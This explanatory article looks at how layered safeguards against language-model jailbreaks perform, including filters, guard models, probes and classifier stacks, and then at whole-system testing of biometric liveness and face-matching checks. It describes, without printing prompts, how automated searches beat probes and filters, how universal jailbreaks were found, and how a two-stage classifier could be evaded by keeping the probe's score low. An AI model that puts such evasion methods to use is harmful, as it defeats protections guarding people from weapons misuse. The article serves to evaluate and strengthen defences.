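Companies that offer language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop them from helping with dangerous tasks, like making chemical weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help anyway. Most large companies use several safeguards at once. One is the model itself, which its developers train to refuse such requests.

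### The usual layers

An input filter examines a request before the model answers it. Some use simple statistics. A likelihood filter, for example, flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. A guard model is a separate neural network trained to classify text as allowed or forbidden under a written policy. It can check the request, the answer or both.

A probe reads the protected model's internal activity. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

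$$p=\sigma(w\cdot a+b).$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned from examples, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability of harm. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already calculated the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

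The next layer is the model's own refusals, which operators can strengthen with standing instructions given before every conversation. Finally, an output filter checks the answer. Chatbots show their answers as they write them, so this filter has to classify unfinished text. It can stop the rest of an answer but can't remove what the user has already read. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, therefore trained their output filter to predict, after each token, whether the complete answer would be harmful.

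### Why operators expect different mistakes

The layers use different evidence. A disguised request may get past an input filter, but the answer still has to contain something useful to the attacker, so the output filter has a chance to catch it. Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in safety engineering, because something gets through the stack only where the holes in every slice line up.

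There are also reasons to expect the safeguards to make the same mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that all the safeguards surround the same model, and its tendency to refuse depends heavily on the first few tokens of its answer. An input that disrupts this tendency may also mislead a probe or a likelihood filter. Security guides recommend stacking safeguards on the grounds that their mistakes are probably unrelated, but Alotaibi and Ahmed write that nobody had measured this for any pair of safeguards.

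### Three questions about a stack

To measure it, Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish a harmful request, such as a question about making a weapon, from the prompt an attacker uses to get it answered. They then ask three questions:

1. If the attacker writes new prompts for each safeguard, can the same requests get past all of them separately?
2. If two safeguards receive the same prompt, do they both fail?
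3. If the attacker works against the assembled stack, how often does the attack succeed?

Suppose an attacker has 100 requests and, for each one, can find a prompt that beats safeguard A alone and a prompt that beats safeguard B alone. Both safeguards can then fail on all 100 requests, but they may never fail on the same prompt, because B may block every prompt that beats A and A may block every prompt that beats B. An attacker facing both would look for different prompts that beat the two together, and might find them for 90 requests or for none. That number can't be predicted from how many requests each safeguard fails on separately, or from how often both fail on the same prompt. The formula for two checks uses only how often both fail on the same prompt.

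### Seven safeguards tested one at a time

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, on 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They focused on Vicuna because it refuses less readily, and they needed failures to compare in order to test for shared ones. To find working prompts, they used an automated search that had information about the safeguard being attacked, and they repeated the search three times. A separate language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

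Four of the seven safeguards were a likelihood filter, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, and two probes, one reading an early part of the network and one the middle. The other three were an anomaly filter, which looked for unusual tokens without using a neural network, an instruction telling the model to refuse harmful requests, and a voting safeguard. The voting safeguard sent the model several slightly altered copies of a prompt, checked whether most of the answers refused or complied, and returned an answer of the more common type. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the two filters and the two probes to block 1% of a set of ordinary instructions.

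The table shows the results for Vicuna. The last column gives the share of 100 harmless requests, written as counterparts to the harmful ones, that went unanswered.

| Safeguard | First attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal instruction | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
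| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Voting | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model cut the first attack's success rate from 0.74 to 0.03. Voting helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference. The middle probe blocked 89% of the harmful requests in their plain form but none of the prompts the search produced.

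The second attack used a different kind of search and tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first. It was less successful than the first attack against everything except the guard model, which it beat 19% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that about 81% of attempts against the guard failed. But about 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard helped only slightly, if at all, against this attack. The refusal instruction worked much better here, though it had made no difference to the first attack. A designer who had tested only the first attack would have kept the guard and probably discarded the instruction.

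The number of prompts a safeguard blocks can also overstate its benefit. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of the 514 would have failed without it.

### Do the safeguards share failures?

For the first question, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated how strongly the failures of each pair of safeguards were correlated across the 100 requests. Some requests are easier to get answered than others whatever the safeguard, so they used repeated attacks on Vicuna with no safeguard as a baseline. The correlation between pairs of these runs averaged 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation distinguishably above that level, and the highest was 0.65.

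The experiment could not separate the failures these safeguards share from the agreement between two attacks on an unprotected model. It does not show that the safeguards fail independently, because the correlations for the 15 pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, far above zero. Much of the agreement comes from how hard each request was. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for this, the average correlation for those 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

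The pairs also look like the baseline because five of the six safeguards other than the guard hardly affected the attack. Comparing two of those five is almost the same as comparing two attacks on the bare model.

The guard model's correlations with the others were much lower, between 0.01 and 0.11, but that isn't good evidence of different weaknesses either. The guard's failure rate was 3% and the likelihood filter's was 72%, which limits the correlation between their failures to about 0.11, the value that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured. Apparently, all the requests that got past the guard also got past the likelihood filter.

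Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them, so their results had a correlation of exactly 1 and also matched those of the unprotected model. The guard blocked 786. The correlations on shared prompts therefore mostly showed which safeguards had any effect, rather than which shared a weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in any such test to make this visible.

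### The assembled stack

The third question matters most to an operator. The first attack succeeded in 7 of 300 attempts (2.3%) against all seven safeguards together, and in 9 of 300 (3.0%) against the guard model alone. This difference is too small to show that the other six layers helped.

Without the guard, the remaining six layers together let through 57% of attempts. Voting, the best of the six, had let through 65% on its own, so stacking gave some protection. It gave less than the separate tests suggested, since only 47% of requests had got past all six layers when each was tested alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

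They attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the layers, but chance in the attack could explain much of it. Two attacks on unprotected Vicuna each succeed 74% of the time, but because the correlation between their outcomes is only 0.62, both succeed on about 67% of requests. A prediction that counts only the requests on which both succeed would therefore suggest that two useless safeguards stop some attacks. For two of the four pairs, the prediction was 67%, while the assembled pair let through about 75%. Whatever its cause, the gap supports the advice to test the whole stack.

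The false refusals mentioned earlier are stronger evidence of interactions between safeguards, because no search was involved. The stack refused 83% of the 100 harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. The refusal instruction and the voting safeguard both change what the model receives, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

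The stack refused 398 of the 400 harmless prompts in another set. Researchers choose such prompts because filters tend to mistake them for harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Still, the guard alone refused 26% of the first set, and adding six more layers raised this to 83% without a measurable gain against the first attack. The extra layers might be more useful against the second attack, where the refusal instruction did better than the guard.

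On Llama 2, the full stack stopped all 300 attack attempts but also refused all 500 harmless prompts. The model alone refused half of the attack attempts and 88% of the harmless prompts. Voting may even have helped the attacker on Llama 2. On the same 100 prompts, the attack succeeded 53% of the time with voting and 42% without it, though the difference could be due to chance. Voting relies on small alterations to a prompt spoiling the attack. If the alterations weaken the model's refusals instead, most of the altered copies get a harmful answer, and the safeguard returns one of those answers.

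Both models are small and date from 2023, and the tests covered only single messages. The results are a warning about untested combinations of general-purpose safeguards, but they don't show how well filters can work when a company trains them for its own model.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published detailed results for such filters. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to restrict, and had language models generate training examples from it. They trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model wrote them.

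They first invited 405 people, with rewards of up to $15,000, to search a prototype for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most dangerous questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the surrounding software kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged it. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use.

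Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an improved, more practical version cut the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. This version raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. However, participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

In a successor system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with one that processes the whole exchange, because some harmful exchanges are recognisable only when the request and answer are read together. This gave better protection but took more computation, so they added a less computationally demanding first stage that selects exchanges for the large classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe that passes on about 5.5% of exchanges. The system then combines the scores from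 the probe and the large classifier.

The table compares the versions. A serious weakness here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost of the safeguard, relative to the first system | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
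| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final version saves a lot of computation. Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The size of the fall in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. In the 2026 comparison, the earlier design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the drop is about a third, and both intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one.

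The evidence on protection is encouraging but limited, because it rests on few events. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 queries against the final version. If that version were no better than the one with two classifiers, attackers would still have found at most one serious weakness about half the time, assuming that each query has the same independent chance of success. At the first system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The versions are also harder to compare because they protected different Claude models and later tests used different questions.

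Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours of attacks. The earlier bounty for the version with two classifiers also produced no universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts working outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the layers make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the large classifier's scores correlated less closely with the probe's than with the small classifier's. Combining the probe with the large classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining the two classifiers. They chose the best weights for each combination using the same test data, which slightly inflates the results, though equal weights did nearly as well.

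This is better evidence for combining different kinds of safeguard than anything in the study of seven layers, but the attackers had not optimised those exchanges against the new combination. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is much harder to manipulate than its final output, but the probes tested by Alotaibi and Ahmed failed completely on Vicuna, where the search could check each prompt against the probe. A company that keeps its model and probe private denies attackers that information. Anthropic's probe may also be better, since it reads every part of the network, while each of Alotaibi and Ahmed's read only one.

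The two-stage design also lets an attacker avoid the large classifier by keeping the probe's score low, much as a misrouted file never reaches the right malware scanner. Running both stages on every exchange would remove that risk but also most of the savings in compute.

### False refusals in a released product

Refusal rates depend on how much an operator decides to restrict, so a rate of 0.05% is not typical of every product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with very strict biology filters, which sent flagged questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered one. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company at first diverted almost all biology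 questions and accepted many false alarms, because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms, partly because the company now allows people to look for software vulnerabilities with the model. Some of the improvement therefore comes from changing the policy, and neither percentage measures how many dangerous requests the new filters stop.

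A fallback to a weaker model harms an honest user less than a refusal does, since the user still gets an answer. It also makes a strict filter easier to tolerate. But people who rely on the stronger model for legitimate research lose the ability they chose it for.

### Safeguards inside the model

Filters around a model protect it only while the operator controls access. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the filters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested two safeguards that remain part of the model.

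One safeguard is to remove text about potentially dangerous biology before training, so that the model never learns it. Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters this way and found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models still lacked most of the removed knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could use the same kind of information when the prompt included it.

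The second safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful topics. It stopped models from using information supplied to them, but further training soon undid it, even when the training text was harmless. Each method was strong where the other was weak, so the combination held up better across the range of attacks than either alone. The combination still failed when an attacker exploited both weaknesses together, as did every other defence O'Brien and colleagues tested. Their tests used multiple-choice questions about biology, which measure knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

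### Independent filters

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, compares the safeguards of leading commercial models. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by an expert. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five dangerous fields, such as chemical weapons.

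The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert's included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. None of the 1,500 combinations worked universally on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues credit these two models' stronger resistance to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. That is plausible, but the models also differ in training, and outside testers can't switch the layers off one by one to measure what each contributes.

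They advise developers to use independent input and output filters that examine the whole conversation, because harmful intent can be spread over several messages. They also recommend monitoring the model's internal activity and the reasoning it produces before an answer. A disguised answer may be easier to recognise in that reasoning, which doesn't have to follow the user's instructions about style. They consider text-only filters too easy to evade to be used alone.

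Separate filters can still make the same mistakes, and the leaderboard measures only what gets through each complete system. Its attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas researchers have defeated layered filters by attacking one stage at a time. This is a reason to hide which stage refused a request. Even for fixed attacks, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations of techniques does not rule them out. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, a sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be at least 300,000.

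## Testing the whole system

A bank can buy a liveness check and a face matcher that each did well in laboratory tests and still not know how often a fake will get past both. The two tests may have used different fakes, cameras and thresholds, and the matcher's test may not have included any fakes. Connecting the parts can also change how they behave. For example, the seven language-model safeguards together refused many more harmless requests than expected from their separate refusal rates.

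If a liveness check can veto any login attempt, the share of fakes that get past the whole login can't exceed the share that get past the check. But a limit measured in a laboratory doesn't hold if the login averages its scores instead of giving the check a veto, if its software crops pictures differently from the laboratory's, or if the attacker uses a kind of fake the laboratory didn't try.

### Three error rates

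The current international standard for testing liveness checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, is ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). It defines these rates, among others:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes of one kind that the liveness check accepts as live.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the liveness check refuses as fakes.
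- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostors' attempts with one kind of fake that the full system accepts, after both the liveness check and the matcher.

The following trials are invented. Each row gives the number of attempts and how many got past each stage.

| Who or what was at the camera | Attempts | Passed the liveness check | Passed the liveness check and the matcher |
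|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 200 | 190 | 186 |
| Printed photos of the victim | 100 | 20 | 19 |
| Home-made masks of the victim | 100 | 20 | 2 |

The liveness check refused 10 of 200 genuine users, so the BPCER is 5%. It accepted 20 of 100 photos and 20 of 100 masks, so the APCER is 20% for each. The matcher then accepted 19 of the 20 photos that reached it, because they were good likenesses, but only 2 of the 20 masks, which were poor ones. The IAPAR is therefore 19% for photos and 2% for masks, even though the APCER is the same for both.

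Separate tests could not have revealed this. Suppose another laboratory had tried all 100 masks on the matcher alone and found that it accepted 50. Multiplying the two pass rates, 20% for the liveness check and 50% for the matcher, would predict that 10% of masks get past both stages. Only 2% did, because the masks that looked most like skin happened to look least like the victim. If the matcher had accepted all 20 masks that passed the liveness check, 20% would have got past both stages.

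Averaging the results across kinds of fake would also be misleading, since an attacker who knew these results would use photos. The standard therefore requires testers to rate each kind separately. It gives the example of two systems, each tested 100 times on each of ten kinds of fake. The first detects every fake of nine kinds but none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second detects 85% of every kind. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get past it every time.

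The matcher also rejected four genuine users whom the liveness check had accepted, so the full system's false rejection rate is 7%. The 2023 edition introduced a measure that adds this rate to the IAPAR. In the invented trials, the sum is 26% for photos and 9% for masks. A system that rejected everybody would have a perfect IAPAR of zero but a combined score of 100%.

### What the standard tests leave out

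ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't cover the security of the overall system, so a low IAPAR doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who bypasses the camera. ISO/IEC also caution that error rates measured with one set of fakes may not apply to another, and that different laboratories may get different results with the same kind of fake.

Laboratories use CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), to test defenses against injection attacks. The European standards body CEN published it for an initial period of three years. The Swedish edition, published by SIS in 2026 under the same title, has the same scope. Testers measure how well a system detects injected data and whether it still accepts genuine users. They don't test presentation attacks or the cryptography that protects a phone's secret keys, so a pass doesn't show that a bank can trust a signature from the device.

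An international standard for injection attack detection should follow in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, a sponsored article. An early working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), has three levels of testing. At the middle level, the evaluator has 25 working days and must try at least ten kinds of fake data and two ways of injecting them. The evaluator rates each successful attack by its difficulty and disregards any that is too difficult for the level under test, so a product can pass even if some attacks succeed.

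Under the draft, an evaluator who can't find a way to inject anything in the time allowed doesn't need to make the fake videos. The product has then kept the evaluator out, but a buyer might not realise that nobody has tested whether it would recognise a fake video from someone who found a way in. A product also can't pass if it refuses too many genuine users, and the draft gives more than 15% as an example. The draft strongly recommends a separate presentation attack test for any complete product.

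The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logins, runs a certification programme that tests liveness and matching together. Its *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* describes at least 10,000 tests per product, including spoofs and deepfakes. To pass, a product must have an IAPAR below 4%, refuse fewer than 7% of genuine users and accept fewer than 1% of ordinary impostors (Biometric Update's *Visions for future of digital identity verification converge around interoperability*). The 1% limit is a hundred times the false match rate that NIST allows, although the two measures differ slightly.

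FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) has a section on injection attacks, but Haider notes that the published requirements do not oblige independent laboratories to attempt them. This matters for deepfakes because a laboratory can show one to the camera on a screen, while a criminal may prefer to inject it. FIDO Alliance's *Bias in Biometrics* explains that FIDO assesses bias by comparing false rejections across skin tone, age and gender. That comparison would not reveal whether a system accepts fakes more readily when the victim belongs to a particular group.

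*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's tests of liveness software in isolation. NIST ran 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on stored pictures and videos that the developers had not seen. Many developers' algorithms could detect printed photos, replayed videos and flexible silicone masks. Some other kinds of fake produced high error rates with every algorithm. All the kinds of fake tested were publicly known, so developers could have prepared for them. The evaluation excluded depth sensors, infrared light and checks that ask the user to do something, so it provides little evidence about products that depend on those.

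NIST's current identity guidelines, from 2025, set requirements for services and don't rank products. They limit false matches and require a liveness check. The guidelines now also refer to CEN/TS 18099, according to *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*, a page by the vendor iProov.

### The Homeland Security trials

The US Department of Homeland Security has run two rounds of trials on commercial products for checking identity remotely, both with separate tracks for document checks, face matching and liveness checks. By contrast, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) describes a test of commercial services in which all these parts and the user interface were connected.

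In the second round, DHS tested six active liveness products, which ask the user to do something, and 12 passive ones, which don't. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three active products met the limit on accepting fakes, but only one passive product did. Eight passive products met the limit on refusing genuine users, compared with two active ones. At least seven of those eight passive products therefore accepted too many fakes, which a buyer who looked only at false rejections would have missed.

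The best passive product, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of fakes, refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, and took 2.3 seconds. An active product from Idemia accepted 3.3% of fakes, refused 4.8% of genuine users, and took 23 seconds. Another active product accepted no fakes but refused about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

Ten of 16 face matchers met all of the minimum requirements in their track, while three rejected more than half of genuine matches. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that, on the median product, impostors from the same demographic group as the victim got 11 times as many false matches as random impostors. Someone who steals several identity cards can choose the one whose owner he most resembles, so the false match rate for random impostors understates the risk.

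The document checks did much worse. One rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes.

A weak document check can make good scores on the other checks irrelevant. Suppose an attacker forges an identity document with the victim's name and his own photo, then takes an unaltered selfie. He passes the liveness check because he is a live person, and he passes the matcher because the selfie matches the document's photo. If the document check accepts 13.8% of such forgeries, about 13.8% of these attempts succeed, even if the liveness check and matcher are perfect.

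### Differences between users, phones and rooms

Average error rates can conceal large differences between groups of customers. In the first DHS round, active liveness products failed 9% of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over (Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*). Retries could widen the relative gap. If each try were independent, about one in 1,400 younger users and one in 125 older users would fail three times in a row. If the same people fail every time, the ratio stays at roughly two to one, but far more people in both groups get locked out.

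Products differed even more. Active products accepted between 41% and 94% of genuine users. The median error rate on printed and on-screen fakes was 2%, but one product's was 88%.

Lighting matters too. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive products with 634 paid volunteers on three phone models. In office light and in near darkness, a staff member guided the volunteers and checked the pictures. In a third condition, an app detected the face and took the picture without help. The vendors had set their products to refuse 1% of genuine users, and Howard and colleagues allowed a refusal rate of up to 3% on the worst phone.

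Seven of the nine products met that standard in office light, four met it with automatic capture, and one met it in low light. The table shows the share of genuine users that each of four of the nine products refused on the phone where it performed worst.

| Product | Office light, staff guidance | Automatic capture | Low light, staff guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
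| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |

If tested only in an office, product C would have looked as good as product G. In low light, its error rate was 66% on an iPhone but only 4% on a Samsung phone. Product D had more trouble with automatic capture than with low light. This may be partly because the app cropped faces differently on different phones, but the automatic condition also had warmer, more frontal light, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the app from that of the lighting.

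Howard and colleagues did not test any fakes in this study. A product could do well by accepting nearly everyone, so these figures are useful to a buyer only alongside results from an attack test at the same settings.

### Liveness checks on unfamiliar data

A liveness check can also fail because its training pictures came from one set of cameras and rooms. In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) tested whether large vision models would cope better with unfamiliar cameras and rooms, because these models had already been trained on huge and varied collections of pictures. They kept 24 such models unchanged and trained only a small final layer to separate live faces from fakes. They trained on one of four public datasets at a time and tested on all four.

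Each model's score is the average of its APCER and BPCER, so random guessing would score 50%. The table shows each model's mean score over the four datasets.

| Model | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B, the best on familiar data | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, the best on unfamiliar data | 12.6% | 31.6% |
| DeepPixBiS, a small network built for liveness checks | 3.4% | 43.1% |

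After training on one dataset, DeepPixBiS made no errors on that dataset's test pictures. On the other three, its error rate was between 47% and 61%, no better than guessing. All four datasets consist of live faces, printed photos and replayed videos, with no new kinds of attack such as masks or generated faces, so a change of camera, lighting or printing was apparently enough to make the models fail.

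The results are probably worse than a commercial product's would be. Lorenz and colleagues trained on one small dataset at a time, and they point out that other researchers have greatly reduced such errors by adapting the whole model to the task. The average error also combines accepted fakes with refused genuine users, so an error of 32% could mean that a model accepted 64% of fakes and refused no genuine users, or the reverse. Still, a low error rate on familiar data was a poor guide to the rate on unfamiliar data, and a bank's customers will use cameras and rooms that no test collection contains.

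### When no attack succeeds

Several vendors advertise tests in which no attack succeeded. How much that proves depends on the number of trials. If each attack succeeds with probability $p$, independently, the chance that all $n$ fail is $(1-p)^n$. The highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

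If 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent tries would have a 9.6% chance of getting in. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a laboratory would need about 30,000 attacks, all of which fail.

Trials are often less informative than one would expect from their number. If the 300 attacks consisted of 30 with each of ten kinds of fake, the true success rate for any one kind could be as high as 9.5%. If they consisted of ten masks shown 30 times each, and each mask either always works or never does, the laboratory has in effect run only ten trials, and up to 26% of such masks might work.

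The formula gives no limit for a type of attack that nobody tried. Even if 300 photos fail, a mask could still work every time, and no number of failed masks rules out a successful attack with an injected video. iProov reports that its product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing, with a false rejection rate of 1.3%. That is evidence of a serious effort to get in, but estimating a success rate requires the number of independent attempts.

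Some laboratories look for weaknesses instead of estimating how often attacks succeed, because this takes fewer trials. Under the ISO/IEC draft on injection attacks, one success reveals a vulnerability, and repeating it once establishes that an attacker could exploit it. This approach suits a security product better than running many routine attacks, but if the testers find no weakness, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how skilled they were.

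### Requirements for a whole-system test

A sound test would give skilled attackers full knowledge of the system and let them improve their fakes after each failure, because defences that stop fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who know how they work. The attackers should work on the complete login, with the same order of stages, thresholds, cropping software and phones that customers will use. They should be free to choose between presentation and injection attacks, as a criminal would be.

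The main result should be joint success, which means that a single attempt passes every stage and gives access to the intended account. Testers should report this for each kind of attack, along with the number of different fakes and the number of people imitated. They should also record which stage stopped each failed attempt. If the matcher stops most of the fakes, the developers will know that the liveness check is contributing little.

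The same test has to measure false rejections at the same thresholds. Otherwise a vendor could pass the attack test with strict settings and sell the product with looser ones. The test should include older users, dim rooms and cheap phones, and count people who give up as well as those the system rejects.

Attackers in the test should also get as many tries as the real system allows. A report should give both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of attackers who eventually succeed, and the same two figures for genuine users.

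These results apply only to the system that the laboratory tested. ISO/IEC warn that even slight changes in hardware or software can make earlier measurements of a liveness check useless. Stored recordings often cannot replace a new test, because many systems use extra sensors whose signals are impractical to save and replay. The testers may have to present physical fakes to the camera again.

That is expensive, so a vendor may be tempted to retest only the part that changed. In the invented trials, the liveness check let through 20 masks and the matcher stopped 18 of them. If the bank replaced that matcher with one more tolerant of changes in a customer's appearance, the IAPAR for masks could rise from 2% to as much as 20%. Retesting only the liveness check would still show it letting through 20% of masks.
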